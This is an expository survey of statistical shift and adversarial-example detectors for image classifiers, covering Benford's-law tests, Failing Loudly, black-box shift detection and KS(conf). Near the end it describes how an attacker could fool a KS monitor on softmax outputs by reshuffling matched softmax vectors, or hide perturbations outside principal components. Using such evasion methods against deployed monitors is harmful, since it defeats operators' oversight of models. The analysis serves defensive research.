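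$$D=\max_{d}\big|\hat F(d)-\log_{10}(1+d)\big|,$$

where $\hat F(d)$ is the share of gradients whose first digit is $d$ or less.

If the left column of a patch has brightness 100 and the right column 104, with no vertical change, the gradient is $4\times4=16$ and its first digit is 1.

Zago and colleagues took 1,000 test images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Besides FGSM they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM-like steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that fools the model. They ran PGD with a limit either on the change to each pixel or on the overall size of the change. For each attack they chose the single threshold that best separated clean from adversarial images, and they repeated this with KL divergence in place of the KS distance. The shares of images on the correct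 side were:

| Attack | KS distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit per pixel | 94.7% | 90.2% |
| PGD, limit on overall size | 81.8% | 67.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 83.3% | 65.1% |

They chose these thresholds using the labels, but the results mostly held up on new images. They fitted a logistic regression to the KS distances of 700 ImageNet images and tested it on 300 others. It was 92% accurate for PGD attacks that limit the change to each pixel and 82% accurate for those that limit the overall size of the change. A neural network that used all 150,528 values of each image reached 93% and 96%, respectively.

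The false-alarm rates are too high for the distance to work as a detector on its own. The precision and recall on the 300 images imply that the logistic regression flagged about 6% of clean images in the first case and 21% in the second. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, those rates would produce roughly 60 or 210 false alarms for each adversarial image.

They also followed eleven ImageNet images through the steps of a PGD attack. The distance often crossed the threshold before the classifier's answer changed, and they suggest that a monitor could use this to catch an attack in progress. This would work only if the attacker sent the intermediate images to the monitored system. PGD needs the model's gradients, so an attacker would normally run it on a private copy and send only the final image. The early crossings also show that the distance responds to altered pixels in general,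 since those images did not yet fool the classifier.

### One image as the sample

As calculated earlier, the KS test has almost no power on a batch of one. Zago and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the pixels of one image as the sample. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so the usual 5% threshold would be 0.006.

That threshold assumes independent values, but neighbouring gradients come from overlapping patches that share six of their nine pixels, and neighbouring pixels are similar to begin with. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2011), in *Goodness-of-fit tests with dependent observations*, derive the effect for time series. With dependent values, the variance of the empirical distribution function becomes

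$$\frac{F(x)\big(1-F(x)\big)}{n}\,\big(1+\Psi(x)\big),$$

where $\Psi$ adds up the dependence between all pairs of values. If $1+\Psi$ were 100 throughout, the 50,176 pixels would be worth about 500 independent ones, and the threshold would be about 0.06. In their simulations the standard formula gave p-values that were much too small. No single correction works for all data, because $\Psi$ depends on how the values are related.

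First digits are also discrete. *Looking for continuous local martingales with the crossing tree* (2009) notes that the null distribution of the KS statistic depends on the reference distribution when the data are discrete, and the study simulated a million datasets for each sample size to find the correct null distribution. For first digits, the standard formula makes p-values too high, which partly offsets the effect of dependence.

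Even with a corrected p-value, a test with enough pixels would reject clean images, because no single photograph follows Benford's law exactly. The distance is better used as a score. An operator could measure it on many clean images and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% per image on similar images without any formula. The operator could also run an ordinary two-sample KS test on the distances from a batch of images, as long as the images are independent.

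### Smaller changes to images

The FGSM experiments used steps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, presumably on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Even the smallest is more than three times the commonly used 8/255. Zago and colleagues give no size for the PGD changes. They found that the deviation from Benford's law grew with the FGSM step, but not simply because larger changes produce more unusual digits.

Take a perfectly flat grey image and move each pixel up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random. About 9% of the gradients stay at zero and have no first digit. Counting all the combinations in a 3 by 3 patch gives the KS distance for the others:

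| Step, in levels out of 255 | KS distance from Benford's law |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.30 |

In a flat region, the distance doesn't shrink with the step, because any change determines every gradient and first digits don't record scale. In a photograph, edges, texture and camera noise also affect the gradients, so a smaller step determines the first digits of fewer pixels. The method should therefore work best on smooth images and lose power once the step is smaller than the camera noise.

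Experiments with ordinary noise also suggest that small changes can go undetected. *On the detection of anomalous or out-of-distribution data in vision models* (O'Mahony, O'Sullivan and Nikolov, 2024) applied Benford's law to ImageNet photographs with artificial blur, fog, low contrast or noise. It took first digits from the discrete cosine transform, which describes each 8 by 8 block of pixels as a sum of waves, and measured their deviation from the law with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence. Blur, fog and low contrast raised the median deviation, so a high deviation is not evidence of an attack. Noise did not raise the median at the lower two of the three severities tested, although it reduced an image classifier's accuracy.

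### Benford–Fourier coefficients

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients*, also start from Benford's law but apply it to the responses inside a neural network. For the $M$ responses $r_m$ in one layer, they compute

$$\hat a_n=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{-2\pi i n\log_{10}|r_m|}$$

for $n=1,\dots,16$ and keep the magnitudes $|\hat a_n|$. If the responses followed Benford's law exactly, the fractional parts of their logarithms would be uniform and the true magnitudes would all be zero. Multiplying every response by a constant doesn't change the magnitudes, so they avoid the dependence on scale that first digits have. (The paper's expanded formula for the magnitude squares each term before adding, which would give $1/\sqrt M$ for every image. This is probably a misprint.)

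Ma and colleagues assume that the responses follow a generalised Gaussian distribution, a family that includes the normal and the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution. The true magnitude then depends only on the distribution's shape. For $n=1$ it is 0.166 for a normal and 0.057 for a Laplace. If the $M$ responses are independent, the average estimation error is $\tfrac12\sqrt{\pi/M}$, which is 0.009 for a layer with 10,000 responses. For ten responses it is 0.28, too large to tell the two shapes apart.

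Ma and colleagues detect adversarial images with a support vector machine trained on the magnitudes from all layers for clean, slightly noisy and adversarial images. They use KS tests only to check their assumptions that softmax vectors follow a generalised Gaussian distribution and that the magnitudes from the softmax layer differ between clean and adversarial images. For one ImageNet network, the p-value averaged over the 16 magnitudes was 0.000 when comparing clean with adversarial images and at least 0.998 when comparing clean with noisy ones. An average of p-values is not itself a p-value, but the difference between the two comparisons is clear.

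The same tests also show why a KS monitor on these magnitudes could raise false alarms. For another network, AlexNet, the average p-value was 0.000 between clean training images and clean images of the same classes that Ma and colleagues had collected online. Changing the source of the photographs was enough to shift the distribution.

The trained detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image above a random benign one, was at least 96.9% for all four attacks when it was trained and tested on the same attack. Two of these attacks used a perturbation limit of 0.3, while the other two, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, search for small changes. The AUROC for Carlini–Wagner was at least 99.1% whichever attack the detector was trained on, but for DeepFool on CIFAR-10 it fell to about 88% when the detector was trained on any of the other three.

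## Failing Loudly: dimension-reduction methods compared on image shifts

Peak power, entropy and first digits each suit one kind of data. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018; published at NeurIPS 2019) compared general-purpose ways of reducing an image to a few numbers, followed by a KS test or another two-sample test. KS tests on a classifier's softmax vectors detected the most shifts. KS tests on raw pixels did about as well as those on most of the other summaries, so having thousands of coordinates did not by itself make the tests useless. Detection was weak when only a tenth of the images in a batch had changed.

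### From an image to a few numbers

Rabanser and colleagues tested eight representations of an image:

| Representation | Numbers per image | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 784 or 3,072 | KS or MMD |
| Principal components | 32 | KS or MMD |
| Sparse random projection | 32 | KS or MMD |
| Untrained autoencoder | 32 | KS or MMD |
| Trained autoencoder | 32 | KS or MMD |
| Softmax vector | 10 | KS or MMD |
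| Predicted class (hard label) | 1 | Chi-squared |
| Output of a domain classifier | 1 | Binomial |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the training images vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. It reduces each image to 32 numbers, its coordinates along the first 32 directions. For CIFAR-10, these directions account for roughly 80% of the variance.

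A sparse random projection needs no training. Each of its 32 numbers is a weighted sum of the pixels in which most weights are zero and the rest have equal size and random sign. In the usual version about one weight in $\sqrt D$ is nonzero, where $D$ is the number of coordinates, so each sum uses about 28 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit. (The printed formula seems to have this quantity upside down, since it gives probabilities above 1.)

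An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder, which here compresses each image to 32 numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from them. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image. Rabanser and colleagues also tried an encoder with its initial random weights, which amounts to a random nonlinear projection.

The softmax vector comes from a classifier trained on the original task, here with ten classes. The hard label keeps only the class with the highest probability.

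The domain classifier is a separate network that learns to distinguish reference images from new ones. It trains on half of each sample and then classifies the other half. If the two distributions are the same, it can only guess, so a binomial test checks whether its accuracy differs from 50%. Splitting the samples leaves fewer images for the test. With ten images from each source, the network trains on ten and must classify at least nine of the other ten correctly to detect a shift.

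For representations with several numbers, Rabanser and colleagues ran a KS test on each number with the Bonferroni correction and, separately, a single MMD test with a permutation p-value. Hard labels have no natural order, so they used Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares how often each class occurs in the two samples:

$$X^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}.$$

Here $O$ is the observed count of a class in one sample, $E$ is the count expected if both samples had the same class shares, and the sum covers every class in both samples. With ten classes, the 5% critical value is 16.9.

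### Why classifier outputs can reveal a shift

The idea of testing a classifier's outputs comes from Lipton, Wang and Smola (*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, 2018). They call it black-box shift detection because it needs only the model's outputs. Their justification assumes label shift, in which the shares of the classes change but the images within each class keep the same distribution. During a pneumonia outbreak, for example, more patients are ill, but ill patients' X-rays look the same as before.

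Let $y$ be the true class and $\hat y$ the predicted one. Under label shift, the classifier makes the same mistakes on each class as before, so the new distribution $q$ of its predictions is

$$q(\hat y=i)=\sum_j C_{ij}\,q(y=j),\qquad C_{ij}=P(\hat y=i\mid y=j).$$

The confusion matrix $C$ is the same before and after the shift. If it is invertible, different class shares always give different distributions of predictions. The operator can therefore test for a change in the true class shares, without seeing the true classes, by testing the observed predictions.

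Suppose a classifier flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 1% of everyone else. If a share $\pi$ of patients has pneumonia, the classifier flags $0.01+0.79\pi$ of all patients. When pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5% of patients, the flagged share rises from about 1.1% to 5.0%. At the lower rate, more than nine in ten flagged patients don't have pneumonia, but the flagged share still changes whenever $\pi$ does. The method fails only if the classifier flags patients with and without pneumonia equally often.

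Lipton and colleagues also require that every class in the new data occurs in the training data. They name the KS test, the AD test and MMD as suitable two-sample tests, and they used KS in their experiment, which removed part of one digit class from MNIST. When they removed half the class, the KS test on classifier outputs had more power than a kernel test on the images. The KS test's power increased as they trained the classifier for longer.

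Outside label shift, a change in the distribution of predictions still proves that the inputs have changed, but the inputs can change without changing that distribution. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to know how well the method works despite this limitation.

### Ten simulated shifts

They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 and altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images in ten ways:

- FGSM turned images into adversarial examples.
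- Knock-out removed images of class 0.
- Random noise had a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100, presumably on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.
- Slight, medium and strong image changes combined rotation, translation and zoom. The medium version used rotations of up to 40 degrees.
- One combined shift applied the medium image change to half the images and removed a varying share of class 0.
- The other kept only images of class 0 and applied the medium image change to a varying share of them.

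Batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, but only up to 1,000 for MMD because it takes so much computation. Rabanser and colleagues repeated each setting on five random splits of the data. They fitted the reductions on training images and compared the test images with separate validation images.

Two datasets, three shares and five splits make 30 runs per shift and 300 runs in all. The detection rate is the share of runs in which a test rejected at the 5% level. The rates in *Failing Loudly*, averaged over all ten shifts, were:

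| Representation | Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | KS | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Principal components | KS | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Sparse random projection | KS | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Trained autoencoder | KS | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Softmax vector | KS | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
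| Hard label | Chi-squared | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Domain classifier | Binomial | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | – |
| Principal components | MMD | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.55 | – |
| Sparse random projection | MMD | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.54 | – |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | – |
| Trained autoencoder | MMD | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.59 | – |
| Softmax vector | MMD | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | – |

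A test that ignored the data would reject only 5% of the time, so even a detection rate of 0.2 is well above chance, though Rabanser and colleagues describe rates above 0.5 as better than chance. Differences of one or two percentage points between methods mean little with 300 runs, especially since the runs share the same images and shifts.

KS on softmax vectors leads by more than that at 100 and 1,000 images. At 1,000 it also beats MMD on the same vectors, 0.70 to 0.50, probably because the KS test uses only the order of the values. A confident classifier gives vectors with one probability near 1 and the rest near 0. If that top probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.99 throughout the batch, the vectors move by about 0.01, while vectors for different classes are about 1.4 apart. This shift barely affects MMD with a bandwidth set by the median distance, but it completely changes the order of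 the values.

The hard label discards confidence. If an attack turns as many threes into eights as eights into threes, the class counts stay the same and the chi-squared test cannot detect the attack.

According to the NeurIPS 2019 meta-review, the main argument against accepting *Failing Loudly* was that it did not compare two-sample tests with other methods, but its contribution was still sufficient.

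### What happened to the raw pixels

With 100 images, KS tests on raw pixels detected 36% of the shifts, while MMD, a multivariate test, detected 28%. With 1,000 images, they were level. These results don't support the common claim that one-dimensional tests break down on images and that the operator needs a multivariate test instead. Reducing each image to 32 principal components before the KS tests made no difference with 100 or 1,000 images and worsened detection with 10,000.

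This is partly because, even with the Bonferroni correction, detecting the same gap takes only about 1.4 times as many images with 784 pixels, and 1.6 times as many with 3,072, as with 32 numbers. A reduction that discards information can easily increase the number of images needed by more than that. The correction matters most in very small batches. With 10 images, a gap must exceed 0.7 to be detected in a single pixel, compared with about 0.6 in one of 32 numbers, and the detection rate on raw pixels was only 0.03.

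The choice of shifts also favours the raw-pixel test, because all ten change the marginal distribution of at least some pixels. A translated MNIST digit, for example, has bright pixels where the reference images are nearly always black. Tests on single pixels cannot detect a shift that changes only how pixels vary together, and none of the ten shifts is of this kind. The experiment shows that the test works with many coordinates, but it does not examine this limitation.

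Some of the raw-pixel detections may also be unwelcome. If noise brightens a normally black border pixel in half the MNIST images, even by one brightness level in 255, the KS gap is about 0.5, as it was for FGSM. About 21 images are then enough to trigger an alarm, which the average detection rate would count as a success.

### Easy and hard shifts

Rabanser and colleagues give separate results for each shift for KS on softmax vectors and for MMD on the untrained autoencoder, which was the best representation for MMD:

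| Shift | KS on softmax, 100 images | KS on softmax, 1,000 | MMD on autoencoder, 100 | MMD on autoencoder, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Medium noise | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Strong noise | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Slight image change | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Medium image change | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Strong image change | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
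| FGSM | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Knock-out | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Medium image change and knock-out | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Only class 0, with medium image change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The study included unchanged batches as a check on false alarms, but the tables don't list their rejection rates. The closest available comparison is slight noise, where KS on softmax vectors rejected in at most 3% of runs with batches of up to 100 images and in 10% of runs with 1,000. Frequent false alarms therefore can't explain its high rejection rates on the stronger shifts.

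Knock-out is the only pure label shift, so it is the only case the theory of black-box shift detection fully covers. It was also among the hardest to detect. If class 0 makes up a tenth of the reference and disappears from the batch, the largest KS gap is about 0.1, for the predicted probability of class 0. With ten tests and 10,000 reference images, the corrected threshold falls to 0.1 when the batch has about 300 images. Removing half of class 0 gives a gap of 0.047, which takes a batch of about 1,500 images to detect. Removing a tenth of it gives a gap of only 0.009, which is below the threshold even with a batch of 10,000.

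By this calculation, the test should detect about a third of the knock-out runs at 500 images and two thirds at 10,000. The reported rates are 0.33 and 0.70. Lipton and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the distribution of predictions changes, but the operator may still need thousands of images to detect the change.

The KS test is a poor choice for detecting a change like the loss of class 0, because the gap lies near the upper end of the distribution. The AD test gives more weight to that region, and by the same reasoning it would need about 160 images to detect the loss, compared with 300 for the KS test. A chi-squared test on the hard labels of an accurate classifier would detect it in nearly three quarters of batches of 100. The chi-squared test had one of the lowest average detection rates, but it suits an operator who expects the mix of classes to change.

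### Adversarial examples and partly altered batches

For FGSM, KS on softmax vectors had a detection rate of 0.43 with 100 images and 0.83 with 1,000, averaged over batches in which 10%, 50% or 100% of the images were adversarial. With 100 images, the corrected threshold for the KS statistic is 0.17, but altering a tenth of the batch changes the underlying distribution function by at most 0.1. Nearly all of the 13 detections in 30 runs must therefore come from the 20 runs with 50% or 100% adversarial images, which gives a detection rate of about 65% for those runs. Even with 10,000 images, the test missed the attack in three of the 30 runs.

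Classifier outputs are well suited to detecting FGSM because the attack pushes every image towards a wrong class. Even when the predicted class stays the same, its probability usually falls. Principal components are less suitable. If a small perturbation pointed in a random direction in a CIFAR-10 image, only 32/3,072 of its squared size, about 1%, would lie along the 32 components. Ordinary images also vary most in these directions, so the change would be small compared with normal variation. Rabanser and colleagues give no step size for FGSM, so it is hard to say how these rates would apply to weaker attacks.

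Across all ten shifts, the share of altered images had a large effect:

| Share altered | KS on softmax, 100 images | KS on softmax, 1,000 | MMD on autoencoder, 100 | MMD on autoencoder, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The first row overstates how well the test detects shifts at a 10% share, because in each of the two combined shifts only one component varies with the share. A "10%" batch of the last shift still consists entirely of class 0, and half the images in a "10%" batch of the other combined shift are still rotated, translated or zoomed. With 100 images, KS on softmax vectors detected the class-0 shift in every run and the other in 28 of 30. Together they account for at least 18 of the roughly 25 detections in the 100 runs behind the figure of 0.25. KS therefore detected the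 other eight shifts in about 7 of 80 runs, or 9%, which is not far above the false-alarm rate of 5%.

With 1,000 images, the same subtraction gives about 43%. A monitor that tests batches of 100 would therefore miss nearly every attack that affected a tenth of the inputs. For such cases, Rabanser and colleagues suggest outlier detection, which examines each input separately.

### Shifts that do no harm

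A shift can be real without reducing a model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected such a shift between MNIST's standard training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as random samples from the same source. Many of the test images that the domain classifier ranked as most unusual were sixes, and on average the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

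Rabanser and colleagues then ran KS tests on the pixels of the sixes alone and obtained a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$, below the Bonferroni threshold of $6.3\times10^{-5}$ for 784 pixels. They chose the sixes after looking at the data, but the result would remain significant after also correcting for ten possible digits. The p-value is probably too small, since it assumes independent images and each writer contributed many digits to MNIST. For samples of about 6,000 and 1,000 images, it corresponds to a maximum gap of about 0.12 between the two cumulative distributions. They judged the shift harmless to the classifier.

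The second example in "Failing Loudly" was COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects taken from different angles. The reference images showed the objects rotated by 0 to 175 degrees, and the new images showed them rotated by 180 to 355 degrees. The tests detected this shift, but detected none when the researchers shuffled all the angles together. The classifier remained accurate on the new angles, so an operator who stopped the system at every rejection would have stopped it unnecessarily.

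A p-value doesn't show whether a shift is harmful, because it depends on the batch size as well as the shift. Rabanser and colleagues propose a further check, in which the domain classifier ranks the new images by how confidently it assigns them to the new data. A person labels the top-ranked images, and the operator measures the original model's accuracy on them. If the accuracy is low, the shift is probably harmful.

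They report that this takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there are images, or 10 to 100 labels for a batch of 10,000. With 100 labels and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. With 10 labels, the margin is about 19 points, so they can reveal a collapse in accuracy but not a moderate decline.

The ranking also makes the result a poor estimate of overall accuracy. If a tenth of the images are foggy and the model gets all of those wrong, the foggy images would fill the top of the ranking and the measured accuracy would be 0%, although the model might be right on nearly 90% of the whole batch. The check is better at showing whether the model can handle the unfamiliar images than how often it is wrong overall.

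### Inputs that change while the summary stays the same

Every reduction in the study maps many different images to the same numbers, so an image or the distribution of a whole batch can change without changing the reduced values. Rabanser and colleagues note that such cases are trivial to construct, but expect them to be extremely rare when nobody is trying to evade the test. They explicitly don't offer the method as a defence against worst-case attacks.

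The principal-components summary reduces a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 coordinates to its position along 32 directions. Adding any pattern perpendicular to all 32 leaves the summary unchanged, so an attacker can search the remaining 3,040 dimensions for a pattern that misleads the classifier.

An attack that changes the predicted class must change the softmax vector, so quite the same trick won't work on softmax vectors. But the test compares distributions, so the attacker only has to keep the batch's overall distribution normal. The attacker could record the softmax vectors of 200 ordinary images, shuffle them, and alter each image until the classifier gives it another image's vector. If the vectors match closely enough, the batch contains the same 200 vectors, assigned to different images. KS, AD, MMD and chi-squared tests on the classifier's outputs would then all fail to distinguish it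 from an ordinary batch, although most of its predictions would be wrong.

This attack requires control over the whole batch and probably access to the model. The ten probabilities that summarize each image add up to 1, so the attacker has to match only nine independent numbers per image and can adjust 3,072 pixel values to do it. Larger batches wouldn't help detect the attack, because the test would be comparing two identical distributions.

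The same failure can occur without an attacker. If a camera starts photographing objects outside the ten classes, and the classifier assigns them to those classes with its usual confidence and in the usual proportions, the softmax vectors look normal. Tests on raw pixels or an autoencoder's output might detect the change, so an operator could monitor one of these alongside the softmax vector, but this would mean running more tests and getting more alarms over harmless shifts.

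## KS(conf): testing a classifier's confidence scores in batches

In *Failing Loudly*, KS tests on the whole softmax vector detected more shifts than tests on any other summary. *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2020) uses only the confidence score, so each batch needs a single KS test and no Bonferroni correction. With five image classifiers and a false-alarm rate of 1%, batches of 1,000 images were enough to detect every kind of unfamiliar image tested. But the thresholds are valid only if the images in a batch are independent, so a monitor that tests consecutive video frames can raise alarms when nothing has changed.

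### Calibration and the batch test

The operator first runs the classifier on $n$ images from normal operation and sorts their confidence scores, $Z_1<\dots<Z_n$. (Adding a little random noise separates any equal scores.) KS(conf) then estimates the distribution function by drawing straight lines between neighbouring scores. For a score $z$ between $Z_k$ and $Z_{k+1}$,

$$F(z)=\frac{1}{n+1}\left(k+\frac{z-Z_k}{Z_{k+1}-Z_k}\right),$$

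with $Z_0=0$ and $Z_{n+1}=1$ at the ends.

In use, the monitor converts each new score $z$ to $u=F(z)$. If nothing has changed, the converted scores are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. For a batch of $m$ images with sorted values $u_1,\dots,u_m$, the KS statistic is

$$D=\max_k\,\max\left(u_k-\frac{k-1}{m},\;\frac{k}{m}-u_k\right),$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds the usual threshold for a known reference, $\sqrt{-\ln(\alpha/2)/(2m)}$.

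Suppose the calibration scores are 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.98. A new score of 0.85 is halfway between the second and third, so it converts to 2.5/5, or 0.5. Scores of 0.30 and 0.50 convert to 0.10 and 0.17. For a batch of these three scores, $D$ is 0.5, which is below the exact 5% threshold of 0.71 for three values, so the monitor raises no alarm.

Because the KS statistic depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't matter if the classifier is overconfident. Sun and Lampert add that recalibrating the scores makes no difference, but this is true only of methods that keep the scores in the same order. Temperature scaling, a common method, can change which of two images has the higher score when there are more than two classes, because it flattens or sharpens the softmax vector before the monitor takes its largest entry.

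The method also works with commercial classifiers whose internals the operator can't see, as long as they return a score.

### The limit on single images

A simpler monitor would flag any image whose confidence is below some threshold. To find out how well this could work, Sun and Lampert estimated the total variation distance between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, this is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of scores:

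$$\mathrm{TV}=\max_A|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

Any test on a single score flags the scores in some set $A$. If familiar images have score distribution $P$ and unfamiliar images have $Q$, the false-alarm rate is $P(A)$ and the true-positive rate is $Q(A)$. The difference between these rates therefore can't exceed the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, whatever $A$ is.

This also limits the AUROC, here the probability that a random familiar image has a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. At a false-alarm rate of $x$, the true-positive rate is at most $x+\mathrm{TV}$, and never more than 1. Averaging over all values of $x$ gives

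$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le\tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2.$$

All five networks were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar images were 7,913 photographs from Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), covering ten animal classes that are not among those 1,000, and 3,456 video frames from the DAVIS dataset.

| Network | Error rate on ImageNet | AwA2: TV | AwA2: AUROC | AwA2: highest possible AUROC | DAVIS: TV | DAVIS: AUROC |
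|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet25 | 48.4% | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| SqueezeNet | 45.6% | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| ResNet50 | 25.1% | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| VGG19 | 28.7% | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| NASNetAlarge | 17.5% | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

With ResNet50, a test that flags 1% of familiar images can flag at most 20% of the unfamiliar animals, and with SqueezeNet at most 10%.

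These limits apply only to the confidence score, so a test that uses other information about the image can do better. ODIN, an earlier method, slightly alters each image and rescales the classifier's outputs before taking the score. It raised ResNet50's AUROC on the animals to 0.71, above the limit of 0.67 for the original scores. This was ODIN's largest improvement, even though Sun and Lampert gave it an advantage by choosing its settings on the unfamiliar images themselves.

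### Why batches help

Several independent scores together contain more evidence than one. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, make this argument about AI-written text. If one post is too little to tell whether a person or a program runs an account, a detector can examine many posts from it. For $n$ independent samples, the total variation distance between the two possible sources is

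$$\mathrm{TV}_n=1-e^{-nI+o(n)},$$

where $I$ is a measure of how easily the two distributions can be told apart and $o(n)$ is a term that grows more slowly than $n$. The distance approaches 1 as $n$ grows, unless the distributions are identical.

Chakraborty and colleagues state that the minimum number of samples required is proportional to $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$. This is better read as a number that is always enough, since fewer can suffice. For example, if 10% of the new source's scores fall in a range that never occurs in normal operation, one such score proves that something has changed, and a few dozen samples will almost certainly include one.

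The KS test can also detect smaller deviations in larger batches, because its threshold falls as the batch grows. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.163 for 100 images and 0.051 for 1,000.

The KS gap can't exceed TV, because it considers only sets of the form "all scores at or below $x$". So with 100 images, only ResNet50's gap on the AwA2 animals could be above the threshold. With 1,000 images, all five networks' gaps could be above it.

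The AUROC gives a lower limit on the largest gap between the two distribution functions, because the average gap over the familiar scores equals the AUROC minus one half. ResNet50's largest gap is therefore between 0.14 and 0.19, well above the threshold for 1,000 images. SqueezeNet's is between 0.04 and 0.09, so these limits alone don't show whether 1,000 images are enough. That many were enough in the experiments, which suggests that the true gap is near the top of this range.

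A batch test also raises fewer false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a single-image test flags 1,000 of every 100,000 familiar images, while a test on batches of 1,000 raises one false alarm on average. But a batch takes time to fill, and the test is less sensitive when only some of the images are unfamiliar. If a share $\beta$ of the batch is unfamiliar, the gap is $\beta$ times as large as for a fully unfamiliar batch. For the mixed animals and batches of 1,000, at least 27% of the images must be unfamiliar for the gap to reach the threshold with ResNet50, and at least 57% with SqueezeNet.

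Monitors still use both kinds of test. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares tests on windows of images, including the KS test, with scores for single images. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) runs KS tests on a sliding window of scores from classifiers that check text.

### Tests of the mean, and the bobcats

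Sun and Lampert calibrated the test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and drew unchanged batches from its 100,000 test images. The KS test's false-alarm rate stayed at the intended level for batches of 1 to 1,000 images. A chi-squared test on the predicted classes raised far too many false alarms, because with 1,000 classes most of the expected counts were below 5, the usual minimum for that test.

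They compared KS with tests of the average confidence in a batch. The ordinary mean test raises an alarm when the average is too low, and the two-sided one also when it is too high. Another version averages the logarithms of the scores. Each test used thresholds from many resampled validation batches. With 1,000 images and a 1% false-alarm rate, the detection rates, averaged over the five networks, were:

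| Images in the batch | KS | Mean | Two-sided mean | Mean of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten animal classes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Video frames | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only bats, giraffes, horses, rats or walruses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only dolphins | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Only blue whales | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Only bobcats | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
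| Only seals | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Only sheep | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| One ImageNet image, repeated | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| One AwA2 image, repeated | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| One video frame, repeated | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

The ordinary mean test never detected the bobcats because the networks were more confident on them than on familiar images, possibly because ImageNet has a lynx class and a bobcat is a kind of lynx. The two-sided mean test solves this problem but is unreliable on the blue whales, whose scores differ less from those of familiar images. It detected them at least as well as KS with NASNetAlarge but failed completely with VGG19. The KS test can detect a change in the shape of the score distribution even when the average stays nearly the same.

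The mean test is a good choice when confidence simply falls, and in several of the easier cases it needed slightly smaller batches than KS. Sun and Lampert suggest developing a one-sided version of their method, since confidence usually falls on unfamiliar data. The standard one-sided KS test would need about 13% fewer images at the 1% level, but a version that detects only lower scores would probably have missed the bobcats too.

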